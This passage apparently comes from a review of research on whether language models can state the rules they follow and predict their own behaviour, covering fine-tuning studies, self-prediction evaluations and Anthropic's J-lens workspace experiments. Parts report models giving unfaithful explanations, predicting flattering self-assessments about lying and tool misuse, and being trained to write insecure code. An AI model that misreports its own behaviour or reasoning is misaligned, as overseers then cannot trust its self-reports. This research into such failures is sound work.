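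*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary report from Brown University, tested a small Llama model that labelled an object and then stated the rule. When the researchers swapped the label before the model stated the rule, for example from False to True, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. When they instead replaced the object with one that should have received the same label, the rule still changed in a meaningful way about 80% of the time. These results suggest that the model was not reporting one settled rule.

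The report sets out several ways in which a label and a stated rule can come to agree:

- A single internal rule produces both.
- The model labels the object in one way and later infers a rule from the examples.
- The model infers the rule from the examples together with its own label, so that the rule justifies the label.
- The model states a rule first and then uses it to choose the label.

The results with swapped labels point to the third explanation, at least for this model. The model's own label serves as one more example in the prompt that the rule has to fit. The result may not hold for larger models, since this one struggled to label objects and state rules together, and the researchers tried only a few rules.

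### Acting on a rule

Correct labels are weak evidence that a model follows a rule, since it can get many of them right by luck. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could act on a rule over several steps. In their text game, Hero's Journey, a warrior must buy the right weapon, travel to a castle and defeat its guardian. The model reads accounts of earlier journeys and has to work out how a guardian's class and role determine what is needed. In one task, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour. The hidden rules concern weapons in four of the eight tasks and extra steps in the other four, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon.

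A model could win by trying everything, so Zheng and colleagues multiplied its success rate by a measure of efficiency:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try every option, and t is the number the model used. With nine options, succeeding on the first attempt scores 1, succeeding on the third scores 0.25, and succeeding on the ninth scores 0. In a separate question, the model had to describe the rule, and another model marked its answer from 0 to 2.

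Across 48 combinations of model and task, the correlation between how well the model described the rule and how efficiently it played was 0.54. For people it was 0.85, though only seven took part. The models' correlation was 0.72 for rules about weapons and 0.36 for rules about extra steps, which was not statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would not show that the same knowledge produces both scores, because more capable models tend to do better at both, and some rules are easier both to describe and to follow.

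Some models played fairly efficiently although their descriptions of the rules scored close to zero. They did better than people who had missed the rule, so they might have learned it without being able to state it. But in one task, Zheng and colleagues found signs of copying. As they added more accounts of earlier journeys, performance rose and then fell, following the chance of picking the right weapon at random from those mentioned. It did not depend on whether the accounts contained enough information to work out the rule. In several other tasks, performance rose until there was enough information and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were inferring the rule.

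A contest held in July 2026 provides much stronger evidence that models can state rules. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada et al., 2026) tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where secondary-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples and earn marks for explaining the rules as well as using them. Members of the official jury graded the answers of five AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth.

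The jurors noticed that the models sometimes explained the same feature of a language differently from one question to the next. In a problem about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini 3.6 Flash first wrote that words for objects came from doubling words for colours. When later asked directly how the colour words were formed, it correctly answered that some came from doubling and others from comparison. Sánchez and colleagues had asked for a separate explanation with each question, which may have encouraged such inconsistencies. A model that gives the wrong rule in one answer may therefore still be able to give the right one in another, although Gemini may have worked out the right rule only when it had to explain it.

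### Rules learned only through training

In the experiments described so far, the model could still see the examples when it stated its rule. Fine-tuning lets researchers teach a model the task and then question it without the examples. In an informal experiment in 2026, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, two fairly small open models, to do four tasks without writing out any reasoning. They then asked the models to explain their answers and the rules of each task.

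The simplest task was to sort a list of numbers into increasing order. The second task used two tables, one linking Greek letters to numbers and the other linking numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and output the colour that matched the difference. For example, given alpha and beta, if alpha is 9, beta is 4 and 5 is red, the answer is red. The instructions contained no mention of subtraction. The tables changed every time, so the model could not memorise the answers.

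The third task was an invented game on a four-by-four grid, in which a piece could capture its opponent only from certain "hot" squares. The last task was to find the first move in a chess puzzle.

Accuracy improved on all four tasks, but the explanations of the grid game and chess did not improve correspondingly. The models invented rules for the grid game, such as one requiring the square between the two pieces to be hot. They often explained the sorting rule correctly, though they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically. Even the correct explanations are weak evidence that the models can state the rule they followed, because they could have just described the sorted list.

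The researchers also trained both models on the grid game while letting them write out their reasoning before each move. The models learned to play but still could not state the rules correctly, and gpt-oss-20b continued to answer that it did not know them.

#### Checking for lucky guesses

In another version of the table task, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, it often correctly stated that the rule was addition, but the version from before training gave the same answer about as often. That earlier version was probably guessing, since adding is an obvious thing to do with two numbers. The trained model's correct answers are therefore not good evidence that it could state the rule it had learned.

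Researchers can check for this by comparing the two rates:

gain = share of correct statements after training − share before training

Suppose a model states the rule correctly 40% of the time before training and 42% after. The gain is only 2 percentage points, although 42% looks respectable on its own. The comparison is fair only if the wording of the question and the marking standard are the same both times.

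A stricter test would follow the two-grammar design that Dienes and Scott used with people. One copy of the model would learn to add, another would learn to subtract, and both would answer the same question. ArticulateRules has some protection against lucky guesses because many of its rules contain randomly chosen words, which a model could hardly guess without seeing the strings.

#### Small models and narrow training

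One objection to the 2026 training experiment is that larger models, especially those trained to reason, might explain themselves better. The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, which is a reasoning model, so the objection about reasoning is weaker, but the experiment provides little evidence about larger models.

The narrowness of the training is a bigger problem. The models often did notably worse when a task changed slightly, for example when they had to insert a number into a list that was already sorted. They may have learned something too specific to the training problems, and so had no general rule to state. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to discuss the game, and they tended to answer questions about it with a move. The researchers mixed in ordinary questions and answers, which only partly prevented this.

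Some fine-tuned models, however, can report simple preferences they acquired in training, such as favoring risky options.

### How to interpret right and wrong statements

A model's wrong statement of its rule is evidence about self-knowledge only if the model could have stated the same rule for someone else's labels. The fine-tuned GPT-3 in ArticulateRules does not meet this condition, because it failed even with 32 labelled strings in its prompt. It was bad at describing patterns in text, whether or not it was using them. The chess explanations have a similar weakness, because training had damaged the models' ability to explain chess in general.

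In a better experiment, researchers would first give the model examples labelled by another system and ask it to infer the rule. Then, with no examples in view, they would ask it about a rule that it had learned through training. If the model passed the first test and failed the second, that would be much clearer evidence that it could not report its own rule. Researchers would still have to try different questions, given how Gemini's explanation changed, and test the model's behaviour on altered inputs to confirm that it had learned the rule.

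Correct statements are also hard to interpret, because the model may not have used the stated rule to make its decisions. In ArticulateRules, GPT-4 might have labelled new strings by comparing them with the 64 examples in its prompt, and worked out the rule from those examples only when asked for it. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that examines its own reasoning from one that outputs the most likely continuation.

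A rule inferred in this way can still be useful if it correctly predicts the model's labels for new inputs. Researchers can test this on inputs that the stated rule and alternative rules would label differently, such as the altered strings in ArticulateRules. To find out whether the model is using information about itself, they have to ask about something an outside observer could not infer from the same examples.

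## Experiments that check whether a self-report is about the model itself

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it knows the fact and an outside observer with the same general knowledge does not. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the human example, since people know they are hungry without watching what they do. A self-report can seem to rest on such access when it doesn't. For example, researchers have asked models to write a "crazy" sentence and then report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next token. The models generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

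Experimenters can exclude this kind of inference in two main ways. One is to train a model to have a property that nobody could guess, and this method has produced the best evidence for asking models about themselves. The other is to put the same question to an outside observer and compare the answers, which has produced most of the evidence against asking them.

### Reporting preferences learned in training

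Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave random preferences to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker picked the option with the higher score:

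score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here each w is a weight and each o is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels can be added together. The numbers in this condo example are invented to show the calculation:

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Adds to A's score | Condo B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.9 | −36 | 0.4 | −16 |
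| Ceiling height | 70 | 0.3 | 21 | 0.8 | 56 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Quiet | −60 | 0.9 | −54 | 0.2 | −12 |
| Walkability | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **−48** | | **44** |

This Macbeth chooses condo B. Most buyers would probably prefer A, which is larger, brighter and quieter, so a guess based on what most buyers prefer would be wrong.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 5,000 choices, 50 for each decision-maker. The training examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. The models then made 5,000 new choices, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights each model was actually using:

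log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, as a share of that attribute's range. For ceiling height in the example, d is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If a model tends to pick the condo with the higher ceiling when the other attributes are equal, the regression gives ceiling height a positive β. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

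In separate runs, with none of its choices in view, each model had to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two condos and output only the five weights. The researchers averaged its answers to ten such prompts and compared them with the weights from the regression. They also questioned the models as they were before fine-tuning, in case the trained models had kept some ordinary preferences and were guessing those. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that the fine-tuned models used:

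| Model that gave the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The reports were informative but often wrong about individual attributes. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

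The models could partly state the weights without seeing any examples, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-3 in ArticulateRules could not state its rules even with labelled strings in the prompt. The weights are structural knowledge because they determine which option the model chooses in any new pair.

A third experiment used 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had learned no weights, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models' reports of the weights they used by default correlated with their choices at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on accurate reports about the original decision-makers raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.70. This suggests the training taught the models something more general about reporting weights. But the weights were no longer random, so a model might get many of them right by knowing what people usually want in a cereal.

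### What the trained models may have learned

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to make the choices Macbeth would make may also have made it inclined to report Macbeth's weights. The model might have learned "Macbeth likes high ceilings" from the examples as a fact about a character. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens.

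Another model trained on the same 5,000 choices might have picked up the same fact, so the experiment doesn't establish privileged access in the strict sense. It does show that models can state a rule that their training never stated. The data might allow a sharper test, since each model's weights differ somewhat from the intended ones. If GPT-4o's reports matched its own deviations more closely than GPT-4o-mini's reports matched them, GPT-4o's reports would contain information that was not in the shared training examples.

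The method comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues on broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky or cautious options, and then asked the models to describe themselves with no examples in the prompt. The models reported their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Some that had learned to write insecure code could output "The code I write is insecure", although the training examples contained no such description.

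Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another possible explanation, that pretraining text may already link unsafe code with statements about producing dangerous code, so training on the code could make the statements more likely too. The same could be true of risk-taking, because people who take risks often describe themselves as risk-takers. This explanation is much less plausible for the condo weights, because the researchers drew them at random and no existing text would link Macbeth with a dislike of quiet.

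### Explanations that help others predict a model

Some of the evidence for asking models about their decisions comes from models without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations that 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, gave for ordinary decisions. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would decide about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

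Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11% to about 37%.

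An explanation could help simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The gain was smaller for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The replacement explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the advantage of a model's own explanation may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering and that was not available to the other model. However, the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning, also had a small advantage.

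Some explanations made predictions worse. About 6 to 15% of all explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would avoid active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

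Models from different families may interpret the same patient description differently, so one model could explain another's decisions less well just because the two think differently. This problem also affects a well-known 2024 experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character. They trained other models on the same facts about those answers, and each model still predicted itself better than the others could. Song and colleagues object that any model resembles itself more than it resembles another model, so it could have this advantage without using private information about itself.

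The remedy is to use an outside observer that is almost the same model. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. They took two measurements for each pair of sentences. The first was the model's preference according to its string probabilities:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

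For the second, they asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They also asked about one sentence at a time. They then correlated each model's prompted answers with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. If a model has privileged access to its preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

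The correlations between models' answers and probabilities were weak, never above 0.25 even within one model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of versions trained with different random seeds. Answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but there was no further advantage when the two models were the same. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked models which of two words better continued a text. That experiment included nonsense sentences and random words, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on.

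These prompts asked about English, however, and not about the model. A model that answered from what grammar books say would be answering well, even if its own probabilities were different. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating such answers as reports of the model's own judgements, but weaker evidence about questions that explicitly concern the model. (Whether prompts or probabilities better reveal a model's knowledge of grammar is a separate matter.)

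*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a version of Binder's test to claims about the model's own behaviour. Researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how their own answers would change under altered conditions. They also trained each model on the same kind of data about the other. Training improved the predictions substantially, but each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

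*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how to reconcile the earlier findings. A model may predict its own behavior better than a different model can because it has access to its own learned concepts, which the other model only partly shares. It could work out what it would answer and then report some property of that answer, just as a person asked for the third letter of their reply has to think of the reply first. This would help the model predict its answers without requiring any awareness of how it reached them.

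### Predicting behaviour across nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict behaviour of more practical concern, such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and treating applicants differently by race or sex. They used nine evaluations and 12 model settings. Six of the settings were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

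Blandfort and Pawar had a model answer exam questions, then had the user insist that a different option was right. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject and asked it to predict that rate. They graded the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model scored well only if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. These identical predictions did not rank the subjects, and the researchers counted them as a correlation of zero.

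The table gives the average correlation across models and evaluations:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given a record of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
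| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact test items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The simplest control is the generic question, which gives the model the same information but replaces "you" with "capable AI agents in general". When the model was shown the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was small enough to be chance, so asking a model about itself gave no detectable advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. In a follow-up, Blandfort and Pawar also removed "you" from the description of the situation, in case the word had prompted the model to imagine itself there. Predictions were still about equally accurate.

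Other models' answers provide a second control. The average of their answers predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own answer did (0.35 against 0.24). This comparison somewhat favours the group, because averaging tends to cancel out individual errors. A fairer test is whether a single model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

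#### How much a perfect predictor could achieve

A low correlation might only mean that the researchers had measured the behaviour poorly. If a model gives in on 6 of 20 questions, another 20 might produce 4 or 8. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect:

ceiling = √reliability

Reliability is the correlation expected between two measurements of the same behaviour. Its square root is the ceiling on how well predictions can be expected to correlate with the measured behaviour, so a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. The researchers excluded cases with reliability below 0.5 and cases where a model never varied. In a typical remaining case, the model's predictions from the exact items reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain the poor results.

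They also had to ask whether there was anything specific to each model to know. If all models behave alike, general knowledge of AI is enough, and a control based on other models will look good whatever self-knowledge a model has. They estimated the share of reliable variation that other models' behaviour leaves unexplained:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour / ceiling)²

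With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share would be 1 − 0.5625, or about 44%. The share was about 4% for knowledge of exam subjects, because the models found the same subjects hard, and 97% for an evaluation in which an airline agent could break company policy. Although much of the behaviour in the airline evaluation was specific to each model, the models' predictions from the test items correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11. This may be partly because the models saw only the opening of a long conversation and had to forecast the rest.

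#### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting their tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. But the training also changed that tendency, slightly in a Gemma model and much more in a Llama model, so the fine-tuned Llama model's report partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning. The researchers measured the behaviour again after training because comparing the new reports only with the old record would not have shown how well the reports described the fine-tuned models.

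The gains were also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar used Binder's method to train Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of its answer to a single prompt, and accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. The average correlation for its reports about its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting a single answer and accurately describing general behaviour seem to be largely separate abilities.

#### A bias towards flattering answers

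Asking about "you" did clearly make models' predictions more favourable than asking about AI agents in general. Working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves. They also predicted slightly higher rates for themselves on exam knowledge, where a high rate is good. So a model's statement that it would not lie or misuse a tool is weak evidence that it won't.

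This pattern suggests that some of the failure is in reporting, since a model may give a graded estimate for AI in general but zero for itself. But when the researchers tried question formats that made an admission less direct, they found no general improvement in self-knowledge. They also did not detect better self-reports in the larger models on the four evaluations they could compare, though their data could not rule out a modest improvement.

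### Do the results conflict?

Plunkett's and Blandfort's experiments seem to conflict, since Plunkett found correlations of about 0.5 and Blandfort found correlations close to zero. The obvious difference is that Plunkett's models reported weights they had just learned, whereas Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about dispositions the models already had. Plunkett's 5,000 examples repeated the same few attributes for each decision-maker and presented little else. Ordinary training has no comparable set of examples showing how often a model gives in to users, and it includes a lot of text about how AI assistants are supposed to behave.

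The age of the disposition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also reported its existing weights for new decision-makers fairly well, at 0.46. Those weights may have been easier to guess. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether another model's reports would have matched GPT-4o's choices equally well, so we don't know whether the 0.46 reflects self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar's evidence suggests that this comparison could show that most of the apparent success doesn't require self-knowledge.

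The two studies also set different standards. One compares a model with its untrained version to check whether it learned its answer in training, while the other compares it with other models to check whether the answer is specific to it. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if any model trained on the same examples would give the same report. Passing the first test is useful for finding out what rule a fine-tuned model learned, but much less useful for finding out whether a particular model will misbehave in ways that other models do not.

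The studies may also differ in what the model has to report. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model answers a single prompt, its activations contain information about that answer, but not about how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. A preference for high ceilings applies across many choices too, but it has to influence each one, so some trace of it should be present whenever the model chooses a condo. This could make the preference easier to report, though neither study looked inside the models to check.

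In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) examined a case in which the information was certainly present during the run. He altered the activations of eight open models and asked each one whether its computation had changed, and he asked the same question in matched control runs with unaltered activations. The answers distinguished altered runs from control runs with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a probe on the same activations, which he tested in two of the models, detected the change with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%.

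One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer was lower when Ferrara had altered its activations, giving a score of 0.647. Some information about the alteration therefore reached the model's output without changing its answer. The models tested had at most 15 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Fine-tuning a model to report this kind of alteration greatly improved its reports, as training had with Plunkett's weights. The model reported almost perfectly, even on alterations that were not in its training. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one particular task, in which case its success would not show that it could report on itself before the training.

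## Measurements of which internal states a model can put into words

Ferrara's probes detected alterations that the models did not report, so information can be present in a model's activations without appearing in its statements. In the more familiar case of addition, researchers know roughly how one model adds two numbers and can compare this with the model's explanation.

### How a model adds, and how it explains adding

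In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activity into features, components that each respond to a recognisable property such as "the sum ends in 5", and worked out which features drove which others. They found that the model used two parallel paths to do the addition.

One path estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digit. A feature that responds to final digits of 6 and 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give the right answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

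When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach:

| | What the model computed | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1 |
| Tens | About 36 plus about 60 is near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| Answer | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 | 95 |

Carrying makes the tens digit depend on the sum of the last digits, but in the circuit the researchers traced, the tens digit comes from the estimate, without carrying. Both methods give 95, so the answer alone could not show that the explanation was false.

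The model also uses the last-digit feature outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which involves adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. One mechanism therefore serves many inputs with the same structure, as Davies's idea of a causal common factor requires, so the model has structural knowledge of addition even though it misdescribes that knowledge.

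The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people carry the one, while its circuit developed because it helped predict sums. This was a single short exchange, and a different question might have produced a better explanation. Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating it with a "Clock" algorithm. This method also differs from carrying the one, and few of the people whose explanations a model learns from would describe addition that way.

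### From an activation to a list of words

The model would find it hard to report its addition circuit if the circuit's internal states had no general influence on what the model says. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, introduces a way to measure such influence, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text.

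The first step is to find out what a small change to an activation does. Let h be the activation at some layer and position, and let f be the model's final state at the same position or a later one. Because of attention, changing h can alter f at many later positions. If the change is small, its effect is roughly proportional to its size:

change in f ≈ (∂f/∂h) × change in h

The Jacobian, ∂f/∂h, is a table of how much each number in f changes when each number in h changes.

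The table differs from one text to another, so the second step is to average it over positions and over a thousand prompts of the kind found in training text:

J = average of ∂f/∂h

The third step converts the result into words. A model already has a table, W, that turns its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same table after J:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

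Here "norm" rescales the numbers as the model itself does before its output, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging separates what an activation means from how the model uses it in one particular text. Suppose we push activations in a direction that stands for "spider" and measure how much this raises the scores of two words. The numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "8" |
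|---|---|---|
| "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A page about garden pests | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| A story set in an attic | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The direction would seem to mean "8" if judged by the first prompt alone. But its average effect favours "spider", and over a thousand varied prompts the average effect on "8" would shrink almost to nothing.

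An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the middle layers. This assumes that every layer represents words in the same way, which is roughly true near the end of the network but not earlier. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens listed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until more than halfway through the network. Removing J-lens directions also disrupted the model's answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing logit-lens directions, which suggests the J-lens comes closer to the directions the model uses.

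### The J-space and the workspace hypothesis

At each layer, the J-lens provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so adding together enough of these directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be formed by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum. These components account for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

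The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of its layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it shows only the next token. In the layers between, it often lists concepts that matter to the task but appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, the brain's specialised processes work largely in isolation, and a person can report something only once it enters a workspace that many of those processes can read. The paper gives the example of someone who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the circuits that adjust their posture. The hypothesis is that the J-space plays a similar part in a language model, so a model should be able to report its contents and reason flexibly with them, while much other processing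 happens outside it.

### Tests of report and silent reasoning

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

This is not very surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on output. A better test compares the J-space with everything else that the model represents about the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a concept, subtracted its average activations for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space component, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to equal strength. Exchanging the J-space components of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in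 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainders did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

The results for silent reasoning are more informative because the construction of the lens doesn't guarantee them. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8" without writing "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to "6". Such swaps redirected the answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions. In a larger set of 90, swapping the J-space components of the hidden concepts worked 61% of the time, while swapping the components outside the J-space worked 28% of the time. The success rate for swaps outside the J-space dropped to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

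One of their arithmetic problems, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, is relevant to Haiku's false explanation. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depths. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model does the first addition outside the J-space. If so, the model could report the result of an addition but not the steps that produced it.

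The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the lens works poorly on numbers. In a separate experiment, the researchers swapped one item for another in questions such as "the capital of France is". This redirected the answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. So 4 and 17 may be in the workspace in a form that the lens misses.

### Using a property without naming it

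To continue a text with lines of equal width, a model has to keep track of how long the lines are. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks, and in each case replaced any numbers in the forties in the J-space with numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal output | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | A line break in about the right place | No change |
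| State the length of a line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern held across 11 passages. The model used the length in all three tasks, but the number entered the J-space only when the model had to state it or do something further with it.

Verb tense gave a similar result. When the model predicted the next word of a past-tense story, it chose a suitable word although "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The researchers also built a probe for the past tense and removed its J-space component. Real past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. When the model was told to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the lens's list and the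 probe's reading stayed about the same.

Finding a word in the lens does not show that the model is using it. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When researchers replaced it with "French", the model changed its answer when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone searching the lens for a rule could therefore miss one that the model follows, or find one that has no effect on the behaviour in question.

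### Which abilities survive without the J-space

To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared the words that the model was already likely to output next, so that they would disrupt its reasoning and not simply block its answer. They then ran it on a battery of 14 tasks:

| Effect of the strongest suppression | Tasks |
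|---|---|
| Little or no change | Judging whether English sentences are acceptable, classifying sentiment, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, multiple-choice knowledge questions |
| Well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarising, recalling trivia, writing sonnets |

Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps contained results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

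The acceptability task is the closest to grammar learning in people. Judging English sentences draws on many rules that most speakers cannot state, whereas a Caesar cipher follows one rule that anyone can state, which is to shift each letter by a fixed number of places. Suppressing the J-space damaged the model's use of the cipher rule but spared its acceptability judgments, as one would expect if rules that work outside the J-space are difficult to articulate.

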